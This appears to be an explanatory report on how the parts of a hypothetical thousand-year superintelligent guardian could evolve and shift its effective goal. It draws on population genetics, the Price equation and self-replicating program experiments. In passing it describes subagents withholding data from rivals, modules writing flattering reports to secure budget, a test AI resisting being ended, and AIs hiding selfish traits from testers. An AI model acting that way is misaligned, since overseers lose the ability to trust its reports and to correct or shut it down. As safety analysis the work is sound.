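# Internal selection among the parts of a long-lived superintelligence

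## What it means for the parts of an AI to evolve

Internal selection is a change in an AI system's make-up that happens because some of its parts persist, spread or gain resources more than others. The idea comes from biology. When a hospital relies on one antibiotic for years, resistant bacteria leave more descendants than the rest, and the population of bacteria in the wards changes without anyone intending it. A very large AI that ran for centuries would also contain a population of programs, stored notes, plans and trained models, which it would start, supply with resources, copy, revise and end. If some of those parts did better than others for reasons that had little to do with the system's job, the system could end up pursuing something its designers never chose, even though its written goal hadn't changed. Whether this could happen is an open question. Nobody has built such a system,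 and the evidence consists of arguments, toy models, a few older programs, analogues in living things and the AI systems now in use.

### A guardian built to last a thousand years

The example throughout is an imaginary AI that engineers design to run for a thousand years, protecting a human population from epidemics, floods and asteroid strikes. It is a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the most capable people at almost every kind of intellectual work. It contains a million subprocesses. A subprocess is any part that runs, stores or decides something and that the system can start, change or end separately, such as a program that monitors hospital admissions, a model that forecasts floods, or a file of lessons from earlier emergencies. In each round, a scheduler evaluates the subprocesses, gives computing time to those that seem useful, copies some and ends others.

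Some of these subprocesses are optimizers, which search possible plans or designs for the one that scores best on some measure. A program that plans evacuation routes is an optimizer, but a log of river levels is not. A few may be subagents, which choose actions in pursuit of an aim of their own. If the route planner began to withhold data from a rival planner to protect its own budget, it would be a subagent. The parts of an AI don't need to be subagents to evolve, just as bacteria evolve without having plans.

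A system's "effective goal" is what its behaviour in fact brings about, whatever goal someone has written down. The guardian's written goal is to keep people safe. Suppose that the scheduler allocates computing time and copies to its forecasters in proportion to the danger they report, which looks sensible because resources ought to go where the danger is. A small accident of revision makes one forecaster's estimates slightly too high. That forecaster gets slightly more computing time and slightly more copies, and its copies overestimate too. Many rounds later, most of the forecasters overestimate the danger, and the guardian is keeping healthy people in shelters against floods that aren't coming. The effective goal has moved from keeping people safe to keeping reported danger down, although nobody changed the written goal and no forecaster had any aim of its own.

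Much internal selection would be harmless. If the scheduler favours forecasters that use less electricity, for example, the system's make-up changes but its effective goal does not. Designers would probably want some selection of this kind, because trying out variants and keeping the better ones is an easy way to improve a system. Selection is a concern only when the change in make-up also changes the effective goal.

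### Three ways for a goal to go wrong

Quite different faults could send people to those shelters needlessly, and only one of those faults is a case of internal selection.

The guardian might have learned the wrong goal in training. Engineers train a model by adjusting it on many examples until its behaviour scores well. The goal it learns can match the intended one on those examples but differ from it elsewhere. If the trainers scored the guardian on recorded flood deaths, it might have learned to protect people, or it might have learned to keep everyone indoors however much this harmed their lives, and both goals would score the same in training on real floods. This kind of fault is present in every copy of the model from the first day.

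Random corruption, unlike selection, has no direction. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a decaying atom that flips one bit in the description of the AI's goal and sets off a cascade of consequences. Such an accident can happen at any time, but accidents in different copies would change them in different ways, so a system that regularly compared its copies could outvote the damaged ones.

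Slow selection among the parts of a running system can produce a fault that was absent at the start and that pushes the system in a consistent direction. For example, an alarmist forecaster spreads because it scores well on the measure the scheduler uses, so every step of the change passes inspection. Comparing copies of the forecaster helps only while alarmists are the minority, because once they are the majority, a vote among the copies would change the accurate forecasters to match them.

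Training errors and flipped bits still matter, because they can supply the small differences that selection acts on. The line between this kind of selection and training isn't perfectly sharp, since training also keeps whatever scores well, and a system that keeps learning after its release never quite stops training. But the distinction matters to anyone who has to judge a design, because a test before launch can only look for faults that already exist, and would miss an alarmist forecaster that first appears in year 212.

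A fault that appears late has not necessarily evolved, though. Turchin and Denkenberger also mention "sleeping" bugs, which an AI's first programmers leave in it by accident and which become apparent only at a very late stage. If one of these appeared in the guardian's six hundredth year, it would have been there from the start and would not have evolved.

### An early list of late failures

The same paper contains an early statement of the risk from within. It sorts several dozen catastrophes by the power of the AI and by whose agency is at fault, and one group concerns a "singleton", a single AI that has come to dominate the world. This group ranges from low-level failures, such as hardware errors and the bugs that a self-improving AI may create each time it rewrites its own code, to high-level conflicts between parts of the AI. Sophisticated self-replicating units inside the AI could make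 it malfunction, as viruses do, and so could egocentric subagents. Conflicting subgoals "may evolve into conflicting subagents" and fight for resources and domination, which the paper says often happens inside human minds and nation-states. The robots of distant space expeditions might also revolt where signals from the centre arrive too late to stop them, and a "child" AI that the system made as a test might resist being ended.

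This is thin evidence. The paper gives each item a sentence or two and doesn't explain how a self-replicating unit would arise or how fast it would spread. Its only precedent is Eurisko, a discovery program from the early 1980s. Some of the items don't require selection, since a distant robot could revolt because of a fault it had at launch. The paper does establish that a single AI with no rivals left may still face competition from its own parts. It also points out a trade-off for the guardian's designers. A less centralized design, more like the Internet, might withstand bugs better but be more prone to "AI wars".

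The paper expresses little concern about this stage because it places the peak of danger earlier, between the first self-improving AI and the moment when an AI or a group of AIs reaches global power. It calls late-stage halting a low-probability event and expresses hope that a superhuman AI would devise a way to recover from most bugs. A goal-directed system also has a general reason to prevent changes to its own final goals. These points are reasonable, but the low probability applies only to halting. A guardian full of alarmist forecasters keeps working, and by its own measures it works better than ever, so a recovery routine that waits for a malfunction would not be triggered.

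### What a small advantage does in a long run

The example depends on time. Suppose that for every copy an accurate forecaster leaves in a round, an alarmist leaves 1 + *s* copies, where *s* is some small number. Each round then multiplies the ratio of alarmists to accurate forecasters by 1 + *s*, and after *t* rounds the ratio is

(starting ratio) × (1 + *s*)^*t*.

Let *s* be 0.001, an advantage of a tenth of one percent. Suppose for simplicity that all million subprocesses are forecasters, that one of them is an alarmist at the start, and that there is one round a day, which is slow for a computer. After a year, the ratio of alarmists to accurate forecasters has grown by a factor of 1.44. After a thousand rounds, or nearly three years, it has grown by a factor of 2.7, and there are two or three alarmists in the whole system. If the engineers retired the guardian after ten years, there would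 be fewer than forty. But alarmists make up about 2 percent of the population after 27 years and half of it after 38, and after 55 years only about one forecaster in five hundred is accurate. With an advantage ten times smaller, alarmists would take about 380 years to reach half the population, and the guardian would still have more than half its life left.

This arithmetic leaves out chance, which eliminates most new variants while they are still rare. It also holds the advantage fixed for decades, although a scheduler might change its rule or detect that the floods never come. The number of parts matters as well as the number of rounds. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay that compares evolution with the training of neural networks, gives the rule of thumb that selection can pick out an advantage only if the advantage multiplied by the effective size of the population is at least one. Below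 that, chance determines the outcome. Among a thousand forecasters, an advantage of a tenth of one percent is right at the threshold. Among a million, the threshold falls to one part in a million, so selection can act on smaller differences in a larger system, and a long life gives those differences time to have an effect.

The wrong parts might have no advantage if an intelligent agent does the selecting. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper about competition among AIs rather than inside one, argues that agents with foresight can select for docility, obedience and non-aggression, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish machines. The paper does grant that AIs which reproduced on their own, in truly Darwinian competition and without human supervision, could be a grave danger. The guardian lies somewhere between these cases, though its intelligent scheduler makes the process much more like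 deliberate breeding than natural selection. Yet the alarmists were never wild or selfish, and the scheduler chose them deliberately, on a criterion it had good reason to think was sound. Its foresight therefore addresses the fear that the parts would run free, but not the risk that the trait it measures differs from the one it wants by a tenth of one percent.

### Thirty thousand agents

In 2018 a system with a great many working parts was a thought experiment, but it is less of one now. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of figures on its own use of AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time that August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's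 Bloomberg article on the same post, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the number as "over 30,000". The guardian would have about thirty times as many parts, a large increase but no longer an absurd one. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from a company filing that the value of this internal use, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026.

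People can already read only a small fraction of what such a population does. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half of the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Other software therefore does most of the monitoring. According to Mint, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Anthropic intends the monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across many agents.

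None of these reports describes internal selection. If the agents all run from a few models, and the company starts each one for a task and stops it afterwards, then thirty thousand of them may be no more able to evolve than thirty thousand open copies of a word processor. Their runs are also far shorter than the guardian's lifespan. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing puzzle in mathematics, had around 10,000 agents working at once and lasted 88 hours.

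That figure comes from the futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), who doubts that using so many agents is a promising way to achieve deeper thought. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents solve many problems faster but add less and less on the harder ones, and the gains may stop altogether. If he is right, nobody will assemble a million subprocesses just to make one mind smarter. They might still do it for a guardian, because most of its work consists of many separate jobs, such as looking after individual rivers and hospitals, and Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can rise in proportion to the number of agents.

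Judging a design like the guardian starts with finding which of its parts vary, pass on their differences and succeed unequally, which are the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution. The next steps are to estimate how fast a favoured part would spread and to inspect the places where it could: planning, continued learning, internal markets, and memory and shared text. This report draws comparisons with genomes, bodies and human minds, then covers the practical questions of whether the system would stop the process by itself, how to build one whose parts can't evolve, and how to detect and repair a shift that happens anyway.

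## Finding what could evolve: variation, copying and unequal success

A million subprocesses are too many to inspect one by one, so the guardian's designers need a test for which parts could evolve. Lewontin (1970) gave biology such a test in *The Units of Selection*, which reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population will evolve.

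The principles allow any kind of inheritance, including culture, and don't mention genes. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still shift in proportion if one divides faster. Lewontin concluded that the principles apply to anything that varies, reproduces and inherits, from molecules to ecosystems. He also complained that biologists had accepted selection on units other than the individual organism with almost no direct evidence, and the same complaint would be fair about much writing about AI.

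One exception he reported came from Spiegelman's laboratory, where an enzyme copied strands of RNA in a test tube. Copying mistakes produced a variant resistant to a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strand every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the variant had no advantage. Whether a part of the guardian has an advantage will likewise depend on which rule the scheduler is using.

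Lewontin restated the conditions in 1985, in a passage that the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes. In this version, heredity means that offspring resemble their parents in the trait itself, which is easier to check in a design than whether successful parents have successful offspring. The chapter interprets the statement as a conditional claim that a population will evolve if it meets the conditions. Whether a given population meets them has to be established separately, and for an AI design that depends on the answers to three questions.

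1. **Variation.** Do parts of the same kind differ in ways that affect what they do?
2. **Heredity.** When the system copies, revises or replaces a part, does the new part resemble its own predecessor more than it resembles the others?
3. **Differential success.** Do some parts leave more successors, or hold more resources, because of those differences?

The word "because" reflects later work. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) reworked the three-part summary, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a version that follows it. In this version, the trait must help cause the success, and the variation must be passed on without a consistent bias in one direction.

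The clause about bias matters in practice because a small correction can cancel weak selection, provided that somebody knows which direction to correct in. Suppose that half of the guardian's forecasters overestimate danger by 10 percent, and that they leave 1.001 copies for every copy the accurate ones leave. Selection then raises the average overestimate by 0.0025 of a percentage point per round. If routine recalibration reduced each overestimating forecaster's error by 0.01 of a percentage point per round, the average would fall instead.

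### Five candidates inside the guardian

The table applies the questions to five kinds of part, with entries deduced from how each kind of software usually works. A learned circuit is a group of connections inside a trained network that together do one job, such as recognising a rising river.

| Candidate | How instances differ | What passes on, and how faithfully | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
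| Running processes | Settings and working state | The program file and its settings, almost perfectly; working state only if the system saves it | More running time, more restarts |
| Learned circuits | Strength and direction of their effect on the network's output | The connections themselves, which persist with small changes through each round of training; exact copies when the system copies the whole network | Keeping or gaining influence over the output |
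| Funded subagents | Strategy, instructions, tools, underlying model | Files, exactly; habits, more loosely, when one subagent writes instructions for its successor | A larger budget, more copies |
| Memory entries | Content and wording | Text, word for word when a reader quotes it and loosely when a reader summarises it | Retrieval, and reappearance in new entries |
| Plans or ideas | Steps, assumptions, emphasis | The gist, which each planner restates in its own terms | Adoption by other planners |

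Funded subagents meet the conditions most clearly, but running processes may not meet them at all. If the scheduler starts every process from the same master file, whatever one process did to get extra time is lost when it ends. If the scheduler instead saves the state of a successful process and starts new ones from it, which is a common and sensible way to avoid repeating work, it supplies the missing heredity.

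Learned circuits show that heredity doesn't require reproduction. Hendrycks points out that the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes, requires only that each version resemble the one before it. A circuit that survives a thousand updates and gains a little influence at each one has no offspring, but it still comes to play a larger part in the network.

For each row of the table, an inspector has to distinguish what is copied from what selection acts on directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes this long-standing distinction as one between replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, and interactors, the wholes on which selection acts directly. In the guardian, the scheduler evaluates a running forecaster but copies a file of settings. If engineers shut down every alarmist but left that file in the library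 the scheduler uses to start new forecasters, it could start more alarmists.

### More and less Darwinian

All five rows could pass the test and still evolve very differently. Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree and places populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely each population resembles the textbook case. *The Selfish Machine* describes several of these dimensions on which the guardian's parts would differ.

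Selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. If errors are too common, they destroy an advantage before selection can build on it, and if there are none, selection has no new variants to act on. In cells with a nucleus, the mutation rate is at most about one per ten billion base pairs copied. Most computer viruses spread at different rates but copy themselves so exactly that they produce no new variants. The guardian's files would also be copied exactly, but the guardian revises them too. Exact copying with occasional revision is close to ideal for selection. By contrast, an idea that each planner restates in its own words may lose its distinctive feature within a few steps.

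A fitness landscape maps traits to success. It is smooth when a small change in a trait makes a small change in success, and rugged when a small change can make a large one. Ordinary program code has a rugged landscape, because changing one instruction usually breaks the program. A forecaster's alarm threshold has a smooth one, because lowering the threshold by one percent raises the reported danger only slightly. Selection can therefore move the threshold a long way in small steps.

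Success also has to depend on a part's intrinsic features. A forecaster assigned to a river that floods every spring might be copied more often than one assigned to a canal, regardless of how good its estimates are. If copying depends mostly on the assignment, the population will still change, but mostly by luck and without a steady direction.

In the textbook case, offspring inherit from their parents, but companies borrow from competitors, and AI developers borrow improvements from each other's models. *The Selfish Machine* argues that natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way. This seems right for whole AIs, or for whole subagents in the guardian. But bacteria also pass genes to each other without reproducing, and antibiotic resistance often spreads this way. Similarly, a fragment of code that any subagent can borrow may itself become the thing that evolves, and it would spread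 faster than if it were copied only when its owner was.

### Wild animals or dogs

The best-developed dispute about selection and AI is about competition between whole systems. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AIs will meet all three conditions. They will vary because different users want different things. They will inherit traits because developers adapt earlier versions, AIs can imitate each other, and developers reuse data and designs that worked before even when they train a model from scratch. They will spread unequally because people adopt what is useful or only appears useful.

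He then argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. A company might give its AI the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". An AI with the first rule has more options and will generally outperform one with the second, so rival companies will copy it. On this view, the conditions for selection are so easy to meet that only its strength remains in question. Hendrycks expects selection to be strong if AIs adapt quickly, come in many varieties and face intense competition.

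In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AIs could meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks establishes selection only in this minimal sense, then draws conclusions that follow only if the selection is blind. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally, but people decide which dogs breed. They have often killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding, so selection has made many breeds meek. This control over reproduction is the usual criterion for domestication. It doesn't guarantee safety, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AIs on purpose. Competition also doesn't have to make a technology worse. Airlines have competed for decades while flying became much safer, because passengers and regulators cared about crashes.

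Hendrycks had anticipated part of this. He argues that people under competition choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their control is partly nominal. He also argues that an AI that understands a test can hide the trait its testers are looking for. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require the selfishness to grow a little in each generation without the designers ever reacting, and they see no good reason to expect that.

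The reply seems to me to succeed against the general claim, because the three conditions alone don't make selfishness likely. It is less successful against the point about nominal control, which depends on facts about companies and regulators that neither side can settle with an analogy. The demand for a trait that grows gradually with no reaction from the designers is easier to meet than it sounds, because the guardian's alarmists meet it without deceiving anyone.

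### When the breeder is the AI itself

Much of Hendrycks's argument doesn't apply as strongly inside a single AI. The pressure he describes comes from rivals, and the guardian has none, so it can remove a harmful subprocess without fearing that a competitor will use a similar one. Hendrycks allows that artificial selection can be powerful when people design a single agent free from competitive pressure and don't weave it into their lives. But his point about dependence still applies. If one subagent has come to run all the dams, ending it would be disruptive even though the guardian has every right to do so.

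The domestication argument looks stronger at first, because the guardian controls nearly all copying inside itself and has far more foresight than any dog breeder. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligence would submit to "a bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution" when it could direct its own development by explicit criteria.

The guardian as a whole has a million parts to evaluate in each round, so it leaves the choice of which forecaster to copy to a scheduler that applies a rule. *The Selfish Machine* mentions in passing a similar process that Darwin called "unconscious selection" and placed between methodical breeding and natural selection. In unconscious selection, people favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. The guardian's scheduler favours alarmists in the same way. The selection isn't blind, since the rule has a purpose, but nobody intended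 the result.

A dog breeder is also separate from the dogs, whereas the scheduler is one of the guardian's subprocesses and gets its picture of the world from the forecasters it judges. If the system revises its selection criteria in light of their reports, alarmist forecasters will gradually change the standard by which they are judged. Dogs may appeal to a breeder's taste, but they have no comparable way to change the breeder's criteria.

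Controlling copying doesn't guarantee control over how the copies turn out. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders worked for centuries without understanding genes, and that breeding experiments sometimes made potatoes poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene. They argue that ignorance of the mechanism doesn't make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. This is a fair point, but a guardian that didn't fully understand its own learned circuits could also produce a harmful trait by accident, and its effective goal could change even if none of its parts were selfish.

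Finally, some of the candidates in the table can spread without being copied by the scheduler. A memory entry spreads when other parts read and repeat it, and a plan spreads when other planners adopt it. Boudry and Friederich say that a domesticated population "goes feral" when it regains control of its own reproduction. The guardian's memory entries and plans might be partly feral from the first day, because nobody thought of reading a note as a way of reproducing it.

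### Copying that nobody planned

Two lines of experiment with small programs suggest that parts could come to copy themselves even if engineers hadn't equipped them to, and that an inspector would need to list more than the parts designed to do so.

The older one is Tierra, a virtual computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built to study evolution. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) reports that he placed a single program of 80 instructions, which only copied itself, in a memory that held 60,000 instructions. The operating system gave each program slices of processor time in turn. When the memory was 80 percent full, the operating system began to remove programs, mostly the oldest and those that made errors. It also flipped bits at random, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that the programs copied. After 400,000 instructions had run, about 375 copies filled the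 memory to the 80 percent threshold.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. One kind could arise from a single flipped bit, which turned the marker for the program's copying routine into the marker for its end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without the copying routine. These offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but when they searched for the missing routine, they found it in a neighbour and ran it there. They could do this because Ray's operating system let programs read and run each other's code, though not overwrite it.

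Programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasite, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that got around it. "Hyper-parasites" also evolved. When a parasite tried to use their copying routine, they kept control of its processor and made it copy them instead. They drove the parasites extinct. Some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups, and cheaters then invaded those groups. Ray had given the first program only the ability to copy itself.

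The 45-instruction parasite is the most useful result for an inspector, because it shows that a part can reproduce without containing any copying code, as long as it has access to another part that does. But Tierra doesn't show copying starting from nothing, since Ray supplied the first copier. He also designed its programming language to tolerate mutations unusually well, because he thought almost any mutation would break a program written in ordinary machine code.

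Other researchers have studied how self-replication begins. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Koza noticed that a random search among programs in the language Lisp could find self-replicating ones. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues did without the search. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a minimal language with ten instructions. In each epoch they paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the combined program, which could overwrite itself, and split it in two again. They gave the programs no task and did not score them. In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs.

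Random mutation seemed to matter little, since takeovers were about as common when the team switched it off. Replicators present by chance at the start didn't explain the result either. In runs of only 128 epochs, takeovers happened 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when the team planted a hand-written replicator at the beginning. The team concluded that replicators arose mainly because the programs rewrote themselves and each other.

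Whether replicators appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself to the neighbouring program, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. They also appeared in code for the Z80, a real processor. None appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions, although planted ones often took over. The shortest replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in an easier variant. They suspect that the odds of a replicator appearing depend largely, though perhaps not entirely, on the length of the simplest one.

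Later work by some of the same researchers has changed the explanation. The 2024 experiments detected replicators only after they had taken over, by measuring how well the soup compressed. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector for individual programs. It runs a program beside random bytes, runs the resulting copy beside fresh random bytes, and after five rounds checks how much of the program survives. Interacting programs produced their first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, while drawing programs completely at random took 29 million. But random drawing took only 450,000 when the team drew half of the bytes from the language's working instructions, and 94,000 when they added one more well-chosen byte value.

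So interaction lets replicators spread, because a replicator that can't write into another program remains a single program, but it is no special help in finding them. When Knierim and colleagues blocked the programs from building longer pieces from copied fragments, replicators still appeared but didn't take over.

None of these rates transfers to the guardian, because its parts have jobs to do, unlike random bytes, and a scheduler would detect a thousand flood monitors that had stopped monitoring floods. But two of the findings are still worrying. Drawing from useful ingredients made replicators much easier to find, and the guardian would consist almost entirely of useful ingredients. Its shortest replicator might also be very short. If any subagent can save a file or start another subagent with one command, a single line of instructions is enough to make a copy, which is closer to the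 one-byte case in Forth than to SUBLEQ.

The later result also helps an inspector decide where to start. Preventing a replicator from ever appearing among a million parts over a thousand years may be hopeless, but a replicator needs a route from one part to the next to take over. Engineers can list those routes by checking which parts the design allows to write to others, run their code or give them instructions. Tierra is a reason to include permission to run code, which Ray did not restrict.

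## Estimating how fast a favoured part could spread

To decide which parts to worry about first, engineers need to know how fast each part that could evolve would spread. They can ignore a part that would need ten thousand years to take over, but not one that would need two days. Population genetics, the mathematics of how inherited variants become common or rare, has formulas for estimating this speed. The main inputs are the variant's advantage, the number of parts and the number of rounds of selection.

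### From one in a million to half

The basic formula is the replicator equation. Suppose that a variant makes up a share *p* of the population, that each of its members leaves *w* copies per round on average, and that the average for the whole population is *w̄*. The variant's share in the next round is

*p*′ = *p* × *w* / *w̄*.

A variant gains share only while it does better than average, and the average rises as it spreads. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, an essay that restates classical results on selection in terms of information, describes each round as multiplying each variant's share by its success and then rescaling the shares so that they add up to one. If a variant with share *p* leaves 1 + *s* copies for every copy the others leave, its share changes by about *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*) per round.

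A variant that starts as one part in a million and has a 1 percent advantage gains about one hundred-millionth of the population in the first round. It needs about 930 rounds to reach 1 percent of the population, but only another 460 to reach half. That is about 1,390 rounds in total, or 58 days if rounds are hourly. For the first 39 days the variant is too rare to have much effect on any average, and engineers who notice it at 1 percent have 19 days left before it reaches half.

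A favoured variant needs roughly ln(1/*p*)/*s* rounds to spread, where *p* is its starting share and *s* is its advantage per round. With an advantage of 0.1 percent, a variant that starts at one in a million needs about 13,800 rounds. Starting at one in a billion adds only half as many again, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. The advantage matters much more, since halving it doubles the number of rounds.

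| Advantage per round | Rounds from one in a million to half | At one round a minute | At one round an hour | At one round a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | 2.4 hours | 6 days | 5 months |
| 1% | 1,390 | 23 hours | 58 days | 3.8 years |
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 10 days | 1.6 years | 38 years |
| 0.01% | 138,000 | 96 days | 16 years | 380 years |

Different parts of one system can have rounds of very different lengths. If the scheduler reassigns processors every minute, a part with a 1 percent advantage could hold half of them within a day. If engineers retrain a shared model once a month, a circuit with the same advantage per retraining would need over a century to spread as far.

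### How chance slows the start

The table assumes that the variant survives, but a variant with a single copy usually doesn't. In the standard model, each part in the new round draws its predecessor at random, with slightly better odds for the favoured variant. The single copy has a 37 percent chance of leaving no successors in the first round.

Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, give the classical formula for the chance that a new variant eventually takes over:

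(1 − e^(−2*N*ₑ*s*/*N*)) / (1 − e^(−2*N*ₑ*s*)).

Here *N* is the number of parts, and *N*ₑ is the effective population, the size of an idealized population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. If the two are equal and large, the formula reduces to about 2*s*. A variant with a 1 percent advantage then has about a 2 percent chance of taking over, and one with a 0.1 percent advantage has about a 0.2 percent chance. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested this rule in a simulated population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each size of advantage, and found that it holds when the advantage is small.

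An estimate should therefore include the wait for a variant that survives. On average, about 500 variants with an advantage of 0.1 percent have to appear before one takes hold. If routine revision produced one such variant a week, the wait would be nearly ten years, much longer than the 1.6 years the survivor would need to spread with hourly rounds.

When the advantage is much smaller than 1/*N*ₑ, the formula gives 1/*N*, the same chance as for a variant with no advantage. This is why the noise threshold mentioned earlier lies where *s* × *N*ₑ is about 1. With hourly rounds, the guardian would go through nearly nine million rounds in a thousand years. That is enough for a surviving variant with an advantage of two parts in a million, just above the guardian's threshold, to reach half the population. But a variant with so small an advantage might have to appear a few hundred thousand times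 before it survived once.

The threshold also limits selection against harmful parts. As *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* explains, selection can't eliminate a harmful variant unless its disadvantage exceeds 1/*N*ₑ. In a department with an effective population of a thousand forecasters, the scheduler couldn't reliably remove a variant that did 0.05 percent worse than the others.

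The effective population can be much smaller than the number of parts. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a variant's survival chance as 2*s*/*ρ*², where *s* is its advantage and *ρ*² measures how unevenly parts leave copies. In the standard model, *ρ*² is close to 1. Suppose that each round the scheduler keeps one forecaster in a hundred, mostly by luck, and makes a hundred copies of each. Then *ρ*² is 99, and a variant with a 1 percent advantage has only about a 0.02 percent chance of taking over. The effective population falls from a million to about 10,000. Small advantages then matter less, but a slightly harmful part can more easily become common by luck.

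Joshi and colleagues point out that a variant may also change the size of the whole population. If the guardian responded to alarming reports by running more forecasters of every kind, a few alarmists would enlarge the population they were competing in. In several of the paper's models, such growth raised the variant's chance of taking over well above 2*s*. The effect disappears in very large populations, so it would matter most in a small department.

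Even when selection determines the long-run result, its effect may not be visible in a single round. Suppose a variant with an advantage of 0.01 percent makes up half of a million parts. Selection adds 0.0025 of a percentage point to its share per round, while chance typically moves the share twenty times as much in either direction. Over 10,000 rounds, selection alone would raise the share from 50 to 73 percent, and chance would typically move it by about 5 points.

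The opposite mistake is to assume that anything that has become more common was selected for. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* warns that neutral and even harmful variants sometimes spread by luck, and that the problem gets worse when researchers scan many sites at once. Anyone who searched a million subprocesses for the fastest growers would find some that had spread only by luck.

### Working out the change in an average

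The replicator equation tracks how common each variant is, but an inspector may care more about an average, such as how much effort the guardian's modules spend on themselves. For that, the inspector can use the Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s. In the form given by Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, it is

*w̄* × Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*).

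Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies a part leaves, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), represents selection and is positive if parts with more of the trait leave more copies. E(*w* × Δ*z*) covers every other cause of change, such as revisions that make a new part differ from its predecessor.

Suppose the guardian has four equal groups of modules, which spend 0, 0, 10 and 20 percent of their effort on securing their own budgets, for example by writing flattering reports for the scheduler or reserving processors they don't need. In one round the groups grow by factors of 1.00, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.05, and no module changes the share of effort it spends this way.

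The average effort is 7.5 percent and the average growth factor is 1.0175. Multiplying each group's effort by its growth factor and averaging the four results gives 7.8. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 7.63, leaves a covariance of about 0.169. Dividing that by 1.0175 gives a rise of 0.166 percentage points, so the average effort goes from 7.5 to about 7.67 percent in one round.

If the growth factors stayed the same, the average would be nearly 16 percent after 50 rounds and over 19 percent after 100. Selection alone could not raise it above 20 percent, because selection changes the proportions of existing groups but does not create modules that spend more. A small correction at each revision could cancel the rise, as recalibration could for the forecasters. It would have to cut self-serving effort by a little over 2 percent of its current level.

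The Price equation by itself describes only one step, so the longer projection depends on the assumption about growth. Frank quotes Nowak and Highfield, who call the equation the equivalent of a tautology and say it can fool people into thinking they have built a model. He agrees that it is a mathematical identity but replies that it can still be useful, because it separates selection from everything else.

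The critics are right that the equation can't predict what the guardian will do unless someone supplies the growth factors. But Frank points out that the equation can be used in reverse. Engineers with a record of which module descended from which could calculate both terms after the fact, without knowing what the scheduler had rewarded. They would still have to check that the trait, rather than the modules' assignments, had caused the growth.

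### A whole with no rivals

In nature, competition between wholes helps restrain selfish parts. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* models cheaters that reproduce faster than cooperators, but groups with more cooperators are more likely to survive, so the outcome depends on selection at both levels. Cancer and meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm, are familiar cases of parts that benefit while harming the body.

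Frank explains that the Price equation can describe selection between groups and within them at the same time. If each entry in the calculation stands for a group, the covariance measures selection between groups, and E(*w* × Δ*z*) includes selection among the members of each group. A lone AI is a single group with no others to differ from, so the covariance is zero and all change in the average comes from inside the AI.

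The writer of *Selection As Noisy Channel* developed a more specific condition in 2026, as part of a theory called "coalitional Darwinism" about how competing replicators can bind themselves into a new individual. Suppose that a part gains an advantage *s* while costing the whole *r* × *s*. The part can spread and persist if

1/*N*(parts) ≤ *s* ≤ 1/(*r* × *N*(wholes)).

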